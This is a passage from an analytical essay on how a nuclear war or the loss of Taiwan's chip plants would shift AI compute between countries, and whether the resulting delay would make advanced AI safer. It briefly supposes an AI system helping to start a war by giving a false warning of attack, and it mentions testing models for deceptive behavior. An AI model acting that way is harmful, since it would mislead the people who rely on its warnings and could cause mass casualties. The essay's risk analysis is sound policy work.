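SMIC would lose few customers in a war. The state-run *Global Times* reported that SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). TSMC earned about 15 times as much.

Experts disagree about whether SMIC's best process is good enough for AI. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), which was based on a teardown of a phone processor made with it, concluded that yields would be too low for the much larger chips in data centres. Huawei has responded by using smaller pieces of silicon. The Ascend 950 contains two of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 in the previous chip. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula used earlier gives 30% for the smaller size and 14% for the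 larger. One version of the 950 has been in mass production since early 2026, so the process is usable for AI, though probably expensive.

Lithography may limit China's chip production for longer than any other constraint. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SMIC made its 7nm chips on machines that China bought from ASML before export restrictions took effect. These are deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than EUV. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers are aiming to make five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130. If a war cut off ASML's spare parts, SMIC's output could fall before Chinese machines were ready to replace the old ones.

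A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, recently showed a prototype light source for an EUV machine and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* similarly gives the late 2030s as the best starting point for a forecast of commercial EUV machines, and the mid-2030s for advanced DUV. Huawei's earlier reported target of volume production with its own EUV machine by 2027 now looks far too optimistic.

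### How a faster flow could overtake a larger stock

Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, argues that China's own chip production would put it ahead. It simulates two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. After an invasion of Taiwan in November 2026, OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' compute, but its supply of new chips falls 18-fold. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in total computing done about two years after the invasion, or after 15 months if OpenBrain doesn't get its rivals' compute.

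The simulation is much too favourable to China. The fivefold growth comes from a forecast for peacetime, when Chinese companies could still get foreign chips. With only domestic production of 0.5 to 1 million H100-equivalents a year, China's stock of 5 million would grow by 10% to 20% in the first year.

China could still overtake the United States later. Suppose American companies never get more than 1.5 million new H100-equivalents a year. China makes 1 million in the first year, twice its estimated domestic output in 2026, and then raises production 2.5-fold every year. If no chips wear out, the stocks after *t* years, in millions, are:

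American stock = 36 + 1.5*t*

Chinese stock = 5 + (2.5^*t* − 1)/1.5

| Years after the war | New American chips | American stock | New Chinese chips | Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 37.5 million | 1.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 39.0 million | 2.5 million | 8.5 million |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 40.5 million | 6.3 million | 14.8 million |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 42.0 million | 15.6 million | 30.4 million |
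| 5 | 1.5 million | 43.5 million | 39.1 million | 69.4 million |

China makes more chips than the United States from the second year, but doesn't have more in total until the fifth. If 9% of chips failed each year, China would take the lead about three months sooner, because more of the American chips would be old.

Both curves make assumptions that favour China. The Chinese curve assumes that by the fifth year China would be making 44 times as much compute as Huawei will in 2026, without new machines from ASML. If Chinese production grew 1.5-fold a year instead, China would not overtake the United States until the eighth year. The American curve assumes that production would stay flat, although new packaging plants should let it grow within two or three years. If American production followed the five-year recovery used earlier and American companies received all the chips, the United States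 would have 111 million H100-equivalents after five years.

There seems to be about a 90% chance that the United States would still have more compute than China three years after losing Taiwan, and about a 70% chance after eight years. The largest uncertainty is how much China could expand its chip production. Even assuming peace, Rhodium Group's estimates of the American lead in 2030 under strict controls range from fivefold to 17-fold, depending on how much Chinese production grows.

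A country with less compute could build advanced AI first. RAND compares total compute to a country's factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or sell them as widely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the outcome depends on whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match the best American one. With 90% of China's chips, such a laboratory would have 4.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have nearly 7 million at the end of 2026 if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. The gap between the laboratories would be much smaller than the sevenfold gap in compute between the two countries.

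### The powers left standing after a general war

After a war between the United States and Russia, China would be the strongest candidate to build advanced AI if neither country attacked it. It would have working fabs and power stations, most of its researchers, and about as much usable compute as the United States. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, as saying that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. Huang wanted to sell chips there, so the figure may be too high, but China clearly has enough researchers to run a frontier project.

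The bigger change would be in who bought Taiwan's chips. The United States might no longer be able to protect Taiwan or enforce its export controls, so China could buy TSMC's chips or threaten Taiwan until it got them. TSMC already has the photomasks for Nvidia's current chips, so it could keep making them even if Nvidia stopped operating. In the earlier estimate for this war, AI chip output would be 42% of its pre-war level, or about 12.6 million H100-equivalents a year. If China got half of that, it would more than double its stock of AI chips in one year.

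After a war between the United States and China, no surviving country would have everything it needed.

| Country or region | Main strengths | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Samsung's processor fabs; most of the world's HBM; Amkor's packaging plants | Imported food and fuel; possible war damage |
| Japan | Chip materials; machines that process wafers; new fabs | Experience of making AI processors in volume |
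| Europe | ASML and Zeiss; AI researchers in London; Intel's fab in Ireland | HBM; large-scale advanced packaging |
| India | About a fifth of the world's chip designers | Leading-edge fabs; large AI data centres |
| Gulf states | Energy; money; new data centres | Fabs; chip engineers |

Engineers in these countries would also have little experience running the largest training jobs. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train the models in a database that Poleg analyses. Some engineers elsewhere work for American companies, though, and could apply what they know.

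South Korea is the best-placed single country, because Samsung makes both leading-edge processors and HBM. Together, South Korea, Japan and Europe would have every stage of production. Harithas (2025) suggested that a bloc of countries with limited access to American chips might take a "Third Way" between the United States and China. Such a bloc would have a much stronger reason to form after a war that wrecked both powers. But if the war destroyed South Korea's plants too, the bloc would depend mainly on Micron's plants in Japan for memory.

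### Building without American design, Dutch machines or Taiwanese production

Huawei has shown that a company outside the United States can design a useful AI chip. Replacing American design software would be harder. CSIS notes that developers would have to start almost from scratch, because the software depends on decades of knowledge about how fabs behave. Survivors could keep using installed copies for years, but these would gradually become less useful as manufacturing processes changed.

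No country could quickly copy ASML. Each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project. China, with enormous state support and an intact economy, has been trying to build its own machines and still seems at least a decade away. Survivors would have to keep existing machines running or go back to older ones.

A country could still train large models on chips made with older machines. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which are made without EUV machines, would need about ten months for the Grok 4 training run, twice as long as the same number of H100s. The run would probably take longer because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. A surviving country with China's present abilities could match the largest known training run, but it would struggle to go much further without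 better algorithms.

If American chip design, ASML's machines and TSMC's plants were all lost, only a country that already had fabs and trained engineers could soon make new chips for advanced AI. India and the Gulf states would have to build a chip industry first, so they would probably depend on existing chips for a decade or more.

### Open-weight models as a starting point

A survivor could use an open-weight model as its first instead of developing one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Kimi K3 appeared to narrow the gap with the best American models, and that most experts measure the American lead in months. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), published by Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models, found that several leading open-weight models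 already ran on Huawei's and other Chinese chips. A country cut off from Nvidia could therefore still run those models.

Open-weight models would help weaker countries most. India could start with nearly the same model as China without paying to train it, but could run fewer copies. RAND points out that the number of AI systems a country can put to work on research or reconstruction depends on its chips.

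This head start may be smaller in a later war. Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models will stop being free to download. If Chinese companies stopped releasing them in 2027 and a war began in 2030, survivors elsewhere might have only three-year-old models.

### From companies to state projects

Competing companies lead AI development today and own most of the world's AI compute. Governments would probably take more control after any large war. If Taiwan were the only loss, the American government could leave companies in charge of their research while deciding who received new chips. After a general war, AI developers might need a government to provide electricity, fuel and guards.

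*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts secret state projects, assassinations, and little room for safety research or international agreements.

China has already built some of the institutions for a state project. CSIS describes a party commission for science and technology, created in 2023, and a national network that pools computing power. It also suggests that China could hide large data centres at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use would look normal. The United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance for one or two years.

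A secret project would avoid most of the scrutiny that companies face now. Outside researchers can test a commercial model because its developer sells access to it. Customers report faults, journalists talk to employees, and unhappy engineers can join a competitor. A military project with no customers would allow none of this. Its only outside critics might be a few officials or legislators with security clearance, who would depend on the project's own staff for information.

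State control could also improve safety. A government could require tests that competing companies might skip, protect model weights better, and stop a dangerous experiment without worrying about losing customers. Whether a wartime government would use these powers cautiously depends largely on how far ahead it thinks its rivals are.

Centralisation can also slow work down. In 2018 China gave its science ministry responsibilities from 15 other state organisations. According to CSIS, administration took up so much of the ministry's attention that the government removed many of these responsibilities in 2023. The United States would probably centralise only partly, as it did in the Manhattan Project, when the army directed the work but private companies built and ran many of the plants. The same engineers might then keep working on AI, but they could no longer publish their results.

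### Export controls and chip monitoring

Export controls on AI chips work because a buyer whom Nvidia turns away has few other suppliers. Chip monitoring also depends on concentrated production. Governments could keep a register of who owns each chip, or require chips that report their location, and they would need to persuade only a few manufacturers to cooperate.

Some chips already get past US export controls. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia alone. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules again in November 2026. According to Rhodium Group, the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres and requires licences for exports to five more countries with a high risk of smuggling.

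If several countries rebuilt their own chip industries after a war, controls would become harder to maintain. If each manufacturing country had an 80% chance of joining a monitoring agreement, independently of the others, the chance that the agreement covered all production would be 80% with one such country and 33% with five. Countries that had just lost their supply of chips would also be reluctant to let a foreign government restrict it.

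ASML could remain a point of control even if fabs spread to more countries, because all of those fabs would need its machines to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could require buyers to accept monitoring. That requirement would not stop a country from making 7nm-class chips on older machines, and it would be less effective once China had its own EUV machines.

Controls on advanced chips would be stronger if only one country could still make them. If South Korea had the only working leading-edge fabs after a war between the United States and China, for example, it could put a monitoring feature in every new chip and refuse to supply anyone who objected. But other countries could not easily monitor South Korea itself, and they might try to steal its technology or seize its plants.

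After a US–Russia war that spared Taiwan, chip production would be as concentrated as before, but the US government, which enforces most of the export controls, might no longer function. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would then have to decide whether to keep restricting sales to China, which might be their largest remaining customer.

Monitoring only new chips would also miss those made before the war. When shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the latest three years account for 94% of the stock, so a new monitoring requirement would soon cover most of the world's compute. In the example of slow American recovery, chips made after the war would account for 11% of the American stock after three years. Inspectors would have to find the other 89% by searching data centres and checking old sales records, some of which the war might have destroyed.

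## Judging whether the delay would make later AI safer

A nuclear war would give researchers more years to learn how to control advanced AI, but it would also take away some of the people, chips and trust they need to use that time well. The delay is most likely to make AI safer if the war puts Taiwan's chip plants out of operation but spares the AI laboratories in California and London, and least likely to do so after a general war between the United States and China.

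### The case for more time

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Safety research includes this work as well as testing and monitoring. In late 2026 the methods are still unreliable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that this makes time valuable, because developers who build each generation of AI before they know how to make it safe may eventually build one that kills or disempowers everyone. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, is discussing deliberate restraint, in which laboratories keep their staff and chips.

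In an interview with Reed, an advocate of slowing AI development now argued that safety needs time more than capabilities do, because developers who end up with a weak model notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. He assumes that each year the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying, and civilisation has a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a well-run slowdown would easily achieve this.

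After a nuclear war, a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more to be worthwhile, because the world would be more dangerous during the delay. If further wars or escaped pathogens raised the yearly chance of a non-AI catastrophe to 0.5%, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by two percentage points to break even.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only while surgeons are improving quickly enough. In his model, the best delay is short if safety research is either very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Most of the best delays he calculates are under ten years.

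A war's delay would last until chipmakers and developers recovered, whereas people who choose a pause can end it when it stops helping. The war's delay would also probably be badly timed. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to move quickly to the edge of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the system they were worried about. If war came several years before that point, they would have only weaker systems to study during a long delay. If it came just before, and most chips survived, developers might finish building the system within months.

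The argument that a war's delay would make AI safer therefore depends on three premises:

1. Safety research continues during the delay.
2. By the time advanced AI arrives, researchers have learned more about making it safe than they would have without the war.
3. Their results survive, and whoever builds advanced AI uses them.

### Whether safety research would continue

Carlsmith describes human alignment researchers as too scarce and too slow for the task, so he hopes AI systems will do much of the work. Many alignment researchers, like other AI researchers, live around San Francisco or in London, so a war confined to East Asia would spare most of them. But the field is small, and an attack on either city could end whole lines of research by killing a few teams.

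The same attack would kill people who work on capabilities, but their knowledge is more widespread. Thousands of engineers in many countries can train a large language model from published methods, while far fewer know how to test one for deceptive behavior.

Some safety research would need little equipment. Researchers can do theory with almost no compute, and they can examine an open-weight model on a few servers. Testing the most capable models is harder because it requires access to a developer's systems and enough chips to run many trials. After the loss of Taiwan, safety teams would compete for scarce chips with colleagues trying to keep up with rival developers. After a general war, survivors might spend the first years securing food, power and medicine.

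Researchers would do more safety work before advanced AI arrives only if enough of their effort survived the war. For a rough calculation, suppose that without a war advanced AI is three years away and researchers do one unit of safety work a year, for a total of three units. In the middle case of the delay estimate, advanced AI arrives after 6.7 years, so researchers would reach the same total if they kept up 45% of their pre-war effort (3/6.7). If safety work would otherwise have grown by 50% a year, the total without a war would be 4.75 units (1 + 1.5 + 2.25), and they would need to keep up 71% of their pre-war effort to match it (4.75/6.7).

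| Case | Advanced AI arrives after | Effort needed if safety work would have stayed level | Effort needed if it would have grown 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.7 years | 53% | 83% |
| Middle | 6.7 years | 45% | 71% |
| Severe | 17.6 years | 17% | 27% |

After a war confined to East Asia, safety research could plausibly stay above half its earlier level, so the second premise would probably hold if the field had not been about to grow quickly. The 17% in the severe case may be harder to reach than it looks, because it is an average over more than 17 years and the effort might be close to zero for the first five or ten. By then some of the experts would have died or forgotten much of what they knew.

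The calculation also treats every year's work as equally useful, which overstates the benefit of long delays. Methods that work on today's models may fail on very different ones, so a year spent with a system close to the dangerous level is probably worth several spent with much earlier ones. If Carlsmith is right that AI systems will do much of the research, much of the safety work in peacetime would happen in the last year or two before advanced AI, and a war would postpone that period without lengthening it.

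As for the third premise, copies of published papers and code would survive around the world, but companies' private tests and monitoring tools might be lost. Even results that survived could go unused. Developers could easily drop a method that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive if a rival seemed close behind, and a secret state project might have no staff who had ever used it.

### Whether advances would come in a better order

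Delaying everything by the same amount would leave the same problems in the same order. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that governments can rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence which technologies come first. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. *Differential technology development* (Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) compares the approach to climate policy, which brings forward low-emission technologies to limit the harm from higher-emission ones.

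Suppose advanced AI is due in three years, but researchers need five to find a reliable way of controlling it. The AI would then arrive two years before the control method. If a war delays the AI by 3.7 years and the method by one, the method is ready after six years and the AI arrives after 6.7, so the method comes first. If the war delays the AI by the same 3.7 years but the method by four, the method is ready after nine years, and the AI arrives 2.3 years before it instead of two.

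The loss of Taiwan's chip production would probably slow capabilities more than safety research at first, because training and running frontier models takes far more chips than most safety research does. This advantage for safety would shrink if developers put all their effort into efficiency, because progress would then come mainly from better algorithms, which need no new fabs.

A war could also advance dangerous technologies ahead of work that could protect people from them. Governments at war would spend much more on AI that finds software flaws or directs weapons than on studying whether AI does what its developers intended. Work on biological weapons needs few advanced chips, so it could continue while AI was delayed. In 2002, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before some other dangerous technologies. He thought it could help people build defences against them, while having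 those technologies first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

One commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* made the related argument that, in an all-out war, a state with a hidden biological weapons programme might release its whole arsenal while its enemies were least able to defend themselves. The post's author asked whether there was any evidence for this, and the commenter gave none. The Soviet Union did run a very large secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, which gives some support to the idea that a state could have a hidden arsenal. Nobody knows whether a government would use one in this way.

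### Whether chips would pile up

One of the main objections to pausing AI development is that it could create an overhang, which is unused hardware or know-how that allows a sudden jump once an obstacle disappears. If governments banned the training of larger models for five years while fabs kept working, developers would have about 300 times as much compute when the ban ended as when it began, at the growth rates used earlier. Safety researchers would have little time to study the new models, and the public would have had no chance to get used to the stages in between.

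A war that stopped chip production would prevent this kind of jump because no new chips would pile up. In the earlier example of a five-year recovery, the world's stock grows about 1.8-fold in the sixth year, 2.4-fold in the seventh and 2.8-fold in the eighth, approaching the pre-war rate of 3.2-fold without exceeding it. Researchers would also apply most new algorithms to existing chips as soon as they found them, so the gains would arrive gradually.

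Smaller jumps are still possible. Some methods help only in models too large for developers to train during a shortage. If researchers had found three of these, each doubling efficiency, the first company with enough new chips could become eight times as efficient almost at once. That is a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude, or about eight months of progress at the pre-war rate of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year (0.5 from hardware and 0.8 from software).

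Idle chips are a larger danger after a general war. By the earlier estimate, 75% of American AI chips might still be intact a year after a war with China, but only 23% would be usable, because the other intact chips would lack power or be held by the military. If the government repaired the grid and released those chips within a few months, developers' compute would more than triple in that time, which is roughly how much it normally grows in a year. People who judged the pace of AI by the output of new fabs would not expect this increase.

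### What happened to other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for jumps of this kind in several hundred graphs. The graphs came from 21 case studies of technological records and a database of 135 technologies, most of which had figures for cost and output. The study looked for steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then unusually fast progress back to the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving during the pause.

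It found only one case that came close. The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War interrupted record attempts. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Over the next two years, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958.

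The example is a weaker guide to AI than it looks, because few people cared about the record. The most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. With more at stake, somebody would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller. A nuclear war would also differ in a more basic way. The Second World War stopped the racing but sped up work on engines, whereas the loss of Taiwan would stop work on chips, the equivalent of engines, while AI developers kept competing.

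Two other candidates, optical cables and particle accelerators, went through slow periods followed by fast ones, but the causes were technical. One generation of cable needed three inventions at the same time, so it came late and brought a large improvement. The United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 is a weak case because the study found no good price data for those years. Industry in general became more efficient during the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

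Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considered navies between the world wars. The American fleet may have followed the overhang pattern, but the other great powers' fleets did not. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels, so we can learn little about technology from this case.

One objection is that AI may differ from other technologies. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies show no overhang because their progress depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another critic argued that deep learning already provides examples of overhang, since researchers have often broken records soon after getting better hardware. Both points are good reasons to worry about a pause on training, but they apply much less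 after a war that damages chip production, because compute would stop getting cheaper.

AI Impacts also suggests why jumps are rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors lose interest, and skilled people move to other fields and come back slowly. A technology's suppliers may also make less progress when they lose a major customer. The point about bans would not apply after a war, since most governments would want chip production restored as soon as possible, but the loss of investors and staff would still make a slow restart more likely than a jump.

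### Fear or caution among the survivors

People disagree most about how survivors would behave. Cotton-Barratt, whose 2024 essay warned that rapid AI progress could make war more likely, also considered whether a nuclear war might be good because it would stop humanity before it built something worse. He thought this was possible but unlikely. He expected a nuclear war to leave most people alive and most technology intact, and to make the surviving powers more fearful and hostile. They would then have stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and would take less care.

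A commenter thought the opposite was quite plausible, because people rebuilding after a catastrophe might fear dangerous technology in general and try hard to avoid another disaster. The commenter also doubted that anyone could reason about such a world with confidence.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he could imagine this reaction if the catastrophe seemed basically accidental, but less easily after a nuclear war. He thought it somewhat more plausible that survivors would create a meaningful world government to avoid repeating history.

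People naturally conclude from an accident that the technology is dangerous, but from an attack that the enemy is dangerous, and they usually respond to a dangerous enemy by trying to become stronger. The mere possibility of an accident has prompted caution among scientists who had no enemy to worry about. In 1974 they suspended experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating a biological hazard. Strict guidelines replaced the moratorium after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, and AI Impacts notes that the rules are still tighter than they were before the moratorium.

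A nuclear war could make survivors cautious about AI in particular if AI had helped to start it, for example by giving a false warning of attack. If the war began over Taiwan's political status, survivors would more likely become cautious about nuclear weapons and see AI as a way to win the next war.

#### Earlier attempts to estimate the effect

Members of LessWrong had argued about the same question years earlier, when advanced AI seemed much further away. One suspected, unhappily, that a nuclear war would reduce existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about it while they rebuilt society. A critic answered that thinking about a future technology in detail is not very productive until there is a credible research programme for building it. The critic also expected that people would think less clearly after a war, and that this would outweigh the extra time.

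The first half of that reply is now a weaker objection to delay, because researchers have capable systems to study and a few more years with them could be very valuable. The second half is still a serious objection.

The critic estimated that nuclear war reduced the chance of a good outcome from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Another member showed what this implied:

reduction = (chance of war) × (chance that the war prevents a good outcome that would otherwise have happened) × (chance of a good outcome without war)

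If the chance of war is one in five and the chance of a good outcome without it is one in four, the first and third terms multiply to 1/20. The critic's estimate then implies that a war would have a 2% to 20% chance of spoiling a good outcome. The second member thought this seemed reasonable, but added that the true effect might still be positive once the benefits of delay were counted.

The critic accepted the point and suggested odds of two to one that a war would do harm rather than an equal amount of good. At those odds, the expected harm is a third of what it would be if harm were certain (2/3 − 1/3). So someone who is quite unsure whether a war would make AI safer should shrink the estimate a good deal, but not to zero.

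Participants in a separate thread discussed how a war between India and Pakistan would affect the odds of a good outcome from AI if the resulting change in climate killed a billion people. One called the question pointless without a detailed model of how AI would develop, including whether faster hardware made a good outcome more or less likely. They also warned against judging a war by its delay alone, since anything big enough to cause a large delay probably changes the odds much more in other ways. Another thought the worst case was that research would continue but the safeguards would disappear. That is still the main risk if a war spares the leading laboratories.

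#### When rivals have a reason to race

Carlsmith gives a simple example of two countries that could both build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If you expect the rival to go slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to go slowly as well.

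It also depends on how much the two sides hate each other. Give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your own country a value of 1, and a world led by the rival a value of *v*. If neither rushes, suppose they share power and the result is worth the average of the two, (1 + *v*)/2. When the rival goes slowly:

value of going slowly = 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2

value of rushing = 0.5 × 1

If you think a world led by the rival would be 40% as good as one led by your own country (*v* = 0.4), going slowly is worth 0.63 and rushing 0.50. If you think it would be worthless, going slowly is worth only 0.45, and rushing is better even if you are certain that the rival won't rush. Rushing becomes the better choice when *v* falls below about 0.11.

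Before a war, American and Chinese leaders might both be above that level. After each side had killed tens of millions of the other's citizens, both might be well below it, and better communication would then not be enough to prevent a race. A war between India and Pakistan would not affect relations between Washington and Beijing in this way, and might even improve them by showing both governments what they had to lose. Real leaders do not calculate like this, and some do not believe that AI could cause extinction. But the example shows how a war could remove the basis for an agreement even if the technology stayed the same.

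Even without a race, a world with one dominant power might not be safer. The commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* who raised biological weapons also argued that a war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries, along with their chip supply, would leave China to lead the development of powerful AI. They feared permanent totalitarianism, with one ruler's values imposed on everyone. The post's author replied that little research has examined how much it matters which kind of government builds advanced AI, and would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing such an outcome this century was below one in 100 million.

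That figure is much too low. The same author put the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, which makes a war more likely than not over 75 years. For the combined chance to stay below one in 100 million, the chance that a nuclear war would lead to permanent dictatorship through AI would have to be less than about one in 50 million. Nobody knows enough about politics after a nuclear war to be that confident. But the author is right that the commenter gave no evidence for a high probability.

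### What governments did after 1945

The years after the Second World War are one real example of how governments treat a dangerous new technology after a terrible war. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority control all nuclear activity that could lead to weapons, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

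Soviet negotiators wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Each side was asking the other to accept the risk in the meantime. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1963 the two countries together had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons.

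Governments did eventually become more cautious about nuclear weapons. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most other countries promised never to acquire them. President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

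This history therefore gives both sides of the argument about survivors some support, but the order of events favours the pessimists. Countries that had just been allies became rivals within a year, while the test ban took 18 years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 23. Losing Taiwan's plants would probably delay advanced AI by two to six years, so if governments followed the same pattern, AI would arrive while they were still racing each other. Only the longest delays, after a general war, would give governments time to become more cautious.

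A ban on dangerous AI training would also be harder to enforce than the 1963 treaty, which banned the nuclear tests that other countries could easily detect from a distance and allowed underground tests to continue. Dangerous AI training would be hard to detect from a distance. Countries can secretly break a ban on something that is easy to hide, as the Soviet Union did when it continued its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

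The case for optimism is that survivors of a general nuclear war might accept inspections that Baruch's contemporaries refused, particularly if neither side had come out ahead. They would have seen their own cities destroyed, whereas the United States in 1946 had used the bomb without suffering a nuclear attack, so its government could think of the bomb as an advantage. One historical case, with a different technology and a different kind of war, cannot settle the matter.

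### The quality of time gained by force

According to the July 2026 model of attacks on compute, the delays from such attacks are "low quality", even where they last for years. A country that bombs another's data centres to stop it building superintelligence proves that it is an immediate threat. The victim then has less reason to treat the attacker generously if the victim later wins the race. The two countries might spend the extra years racing, or the attacker might try to impose inspections by force, which the victim would have strong reason to evade.

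The effect on safety research would be similar. A government whose data centres had been attacked would probably spread its most advanced projects among hardened sites, put soldiers or intelligence officers in charge and prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Outside researchers would lose access. In the model's runs with pooled compute, all the leading company's chips go to AI research, but the model has no figure for how much of that research is about safety.

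*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of the threat of sabotage. It argues that two countries deterring each other would both slow down, instead of speeding up as they would in a race. It predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and hardware don't depend on large data centres in known places. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

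These arguments are compatible. If both sides' fear of an attack delays AI, the years gained may be fairly calm, and a government can use them to negotiate. After an attack, deterrence has failed and each side has learned that the other is willing to strike.

Only part of this applies to a war that was not about AI. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, each would still have learned that the other was dangerous, and military control of AI would still be likely. But data centres would not have to move into bunkers, because nobody had attacked them, and the two countries could make peace without agreeing on who may build superintelligence. Losing Taiwan's chips would also slow both countries, even though neither had targeted AI. If they made peace quickly, they could negotiate limits while the shortage kept both from expanding fast.

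The argument hardly applies to countries outside the fighting. After a US–Russia war, Chinese researchers would have more time, would not have been attacked, and would have no immediate rival of equal strength. They might feel safe enough to be careful, or they might hurry to make a temporary advantage permanent. After an India–Pakistan war, American and Chinese laboratories would carry on much as before, so there would be little extra time.

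If the fighting stayed limited, losing Taiwan's plants would have perhaps a 45% chance of making advanced AI safer when it arrived. The chance might be 35% for a general US–Russia war and 25% for a general US–China war. These are rough judgements, and the evidence is so thin that estimates 15 percentage points higher or lower would be easy to defend.

| Mechanism | Effect on later AI | Strength of evidence | Where it matters most |
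|---|---|---|---|
| More years for safety research | Safer | Moderate; the size of the gain is unknown | Loss of Taiwan's plants, with laboratories intact |
| Loss of safety researchers, chips and access to frontier models | Less safe | Moderate | General wars |
| Capabilities slowed more than safety research | Safer | Weak | The first years after losing Taiwan's plants |
| Military AI and biological weapons brought forward | Less safe | Weak | Any long war between major powers |
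| Jump from a pile of new chips | Less safe | Good evidence that it is rare; a halt in production also removes its cause | A pause on training, not a war on chip production |
| Sudden return of idle chips | Less safe | Weak; based on rough estimates of damage | General wars followed by quick repairs |
| Fear, secrecy and racing | Less safe | Moderate; the years after 1946 are the main case | Wars between the United States and China |
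| Lasting caution about dangerous technology | Safer | Weak to moderate; the nuclear treaties took about 20 years | Very long delays, or a war that AI helped to start |
| Permanent rule by one dominant power | Less safe | Weak and disputed | A general war that leaves one major power standing |
| Hostility and hardened projects after attacks on AI | Less safe | Weak; plausible reasoning without a historical case | A war fought over AI |

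## Weighing the effect on AI against the war itself

A funder deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war has to consider both the war's direct harm and its effect on the danger from AI. The direct harm would almost certainly be enormous. The war could raise or lower the danger from AI, and the chance that it has any effect depends on whether war or advanced AI comes first.

### The calculation

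change in AI risk = (chance that war comes before advanced AI) × (change in the chance of an AI catastrophe if it does)

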